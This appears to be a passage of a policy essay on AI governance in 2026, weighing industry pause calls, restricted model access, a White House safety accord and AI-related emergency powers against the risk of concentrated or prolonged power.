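Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, said in August that it had also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to "pace the frontier", and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Such calls carry political weight. Illinois governor JB Pritzker, quoted by the Cato Institute, argued that politicians should listen when industry leaders "urge us to slow down".

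A call to slow down is consistent with both prudence and self-interest. Slower development would give researchers more time to make AI safe, but if every company slowed by the same amount, the leading companies would also keep their positions. Amodei's commitment to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic is better evidence of prudence than the call, because those evaluators may contradict the company, though they cannot overrule it.

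Restricted access is a closer fit for the argument. In 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave selected partners access so they could fix flaws before attackers found them. The danger was specific, and giving defenders a head start was a reasonable response. But Anthropic chose the partners and the terms, and so decided who would get protection first. That concentrated power in the company, even though the threat was real and its intentions were good.

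Under a recent executive order, parts of the US government will get their own head start, with privileged access to frontier models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners, according to Forethought. Each head start ends at the time limit without anyone having to certify anything, but each new model brings another. If a leading company released a model every two months and the government always used the full 30 days, officials would be ahead of those partners about half the time. Egypt's governments after 2017 similarly stayed within a strict time limit on emergency rule by redeclaring it, although a new AI model is a real change and most of Egypt's redeclarations were not.

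### The White House accord

At the end of September 2026 Donald Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported. Officials met the signatories on 3 December to set some dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists:

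- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce a process for internal controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and will "aim to" have an independent committee of its board review compliance.

Dates let outsiders see whether a company has done what it promised. But each company hires its own auditor, and the committee is part of the company's board, so both are weaker certifiers than a court or regulator would be. The accord is also voluntary, so a company that misses a date breaks no law.

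None of these dates is for a handover, and no leading developer or government appears to have promised to transfer control of advanced AI by a set date to a body that answers to the public. Anthropic has done something partly similar by giving a trust the right to choose a growing share of its board, and eventually a majority. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, but they choose their own successors, so the public cannot replace them. Developers and governments therefore have no promised handover to postpone, unlike Myanmar's generals, who promised an election and kept moving the date.

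The government has also begun to treat AI as a matter for its security officials. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, with the vice-president and the treasury secretary among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Cremer and Kemp call such a move securitisation, which takes an issue out of ordinary politics and makes emergency powers more likely. But a task force falls far short of emergency rule, and the administration has not exaggerated every danger. A government looking for an excuse could have used AI companies' recent discoveries affecting cryptography, but at the December meeting officials repeated their assessment that these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

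### Emergency powers that already cover AI

The United States has had a national emergency concerning AI since 9 August 2023, when Joe Biden declared one over American investment in sensitive technologies in "countries of concern". His order covered semiconductors, quantum computing and AI, and the only country it listed was China, including Hong Kong and Macau. The stated danger was that American money and expertise would help China's armed forces and intelligence services, not that AI would escape human control. Treasury rules under the order took effect in January 2025. They ban some investments in Chinese companies and require investors to report others.

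This emergency has no natural end, since China is unlikely to stop developing these technologies. Biden renewed it for another year in 2024. In December 2025 Congress put similar restrictions into ordinary law through the annual defence act, so the policy can now survive without the emergency. This is a fairly mild form of carry-over, because an elected legislature passed the law and it restricts investors, not voters or opposition parties. The example supports the claim that emergencies over AI can last, but it doesn't show that they keep anyone in office.

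On 2 December 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency on the Senate floor. Gioino (2026) points out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that only the president can do this with legal effect. Sanders wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and he will have a Senate majority behind him when he tries again in January. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”* quotes him as saying he "would rather be safe than sorry," even if AI might proceed safely without safeguards.

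That reasoning would never set a date for giving up an emergency power, because one could always be a little safer. But Sanders demanded that Congress act. A law passed after public debate, which a later Congress could repeal, is much less dangerous in this respect than a presidential declaration that Congress could end only with a veto-proof majority.

The Cato Institute's *No, Senator Sanders, There's Not an AI National Emergency* replied that Sanders was raising a false alarm, and that people might then ignore a real AI emergency, such as a widespread cyberattack. It also argued that requiring government approval for new technology would sacrifice its benefits along with its dangers. That is a fair warning about delay, but OpenAI's accidents that year had given people better reasons for concern than a general dislike of progress.

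State governors may have easier access to emergency powers over AI than Sanders does. According to the Cato Institute, many state laws define a disaster broadly enough to include any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. A governor who declares a disaster can often suspend regulatory statutes, restrict movement and take over private property. Legislators wrote these laws with floods, fires and enemy attacks in mind. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Michigan's supreme court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend an emergency indefinitely, and in 2021 Pennsylvania's voters limited declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them.

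Cato wants states to set such limits for AI before anyone uses the powers. It would require objective, verifiable findings for an emergency declaration, so an AI company's internal warning would not be enough without independent scrutiny. This would keep a steward from certifying an emergency on its own, but a governor facing a fast-moving cyberattack may have only the company's warning to go on. A compromise based on Ackerman's rules would let the governor act on the warning for a week, and the legislature could demand independent evidence before granting more time.
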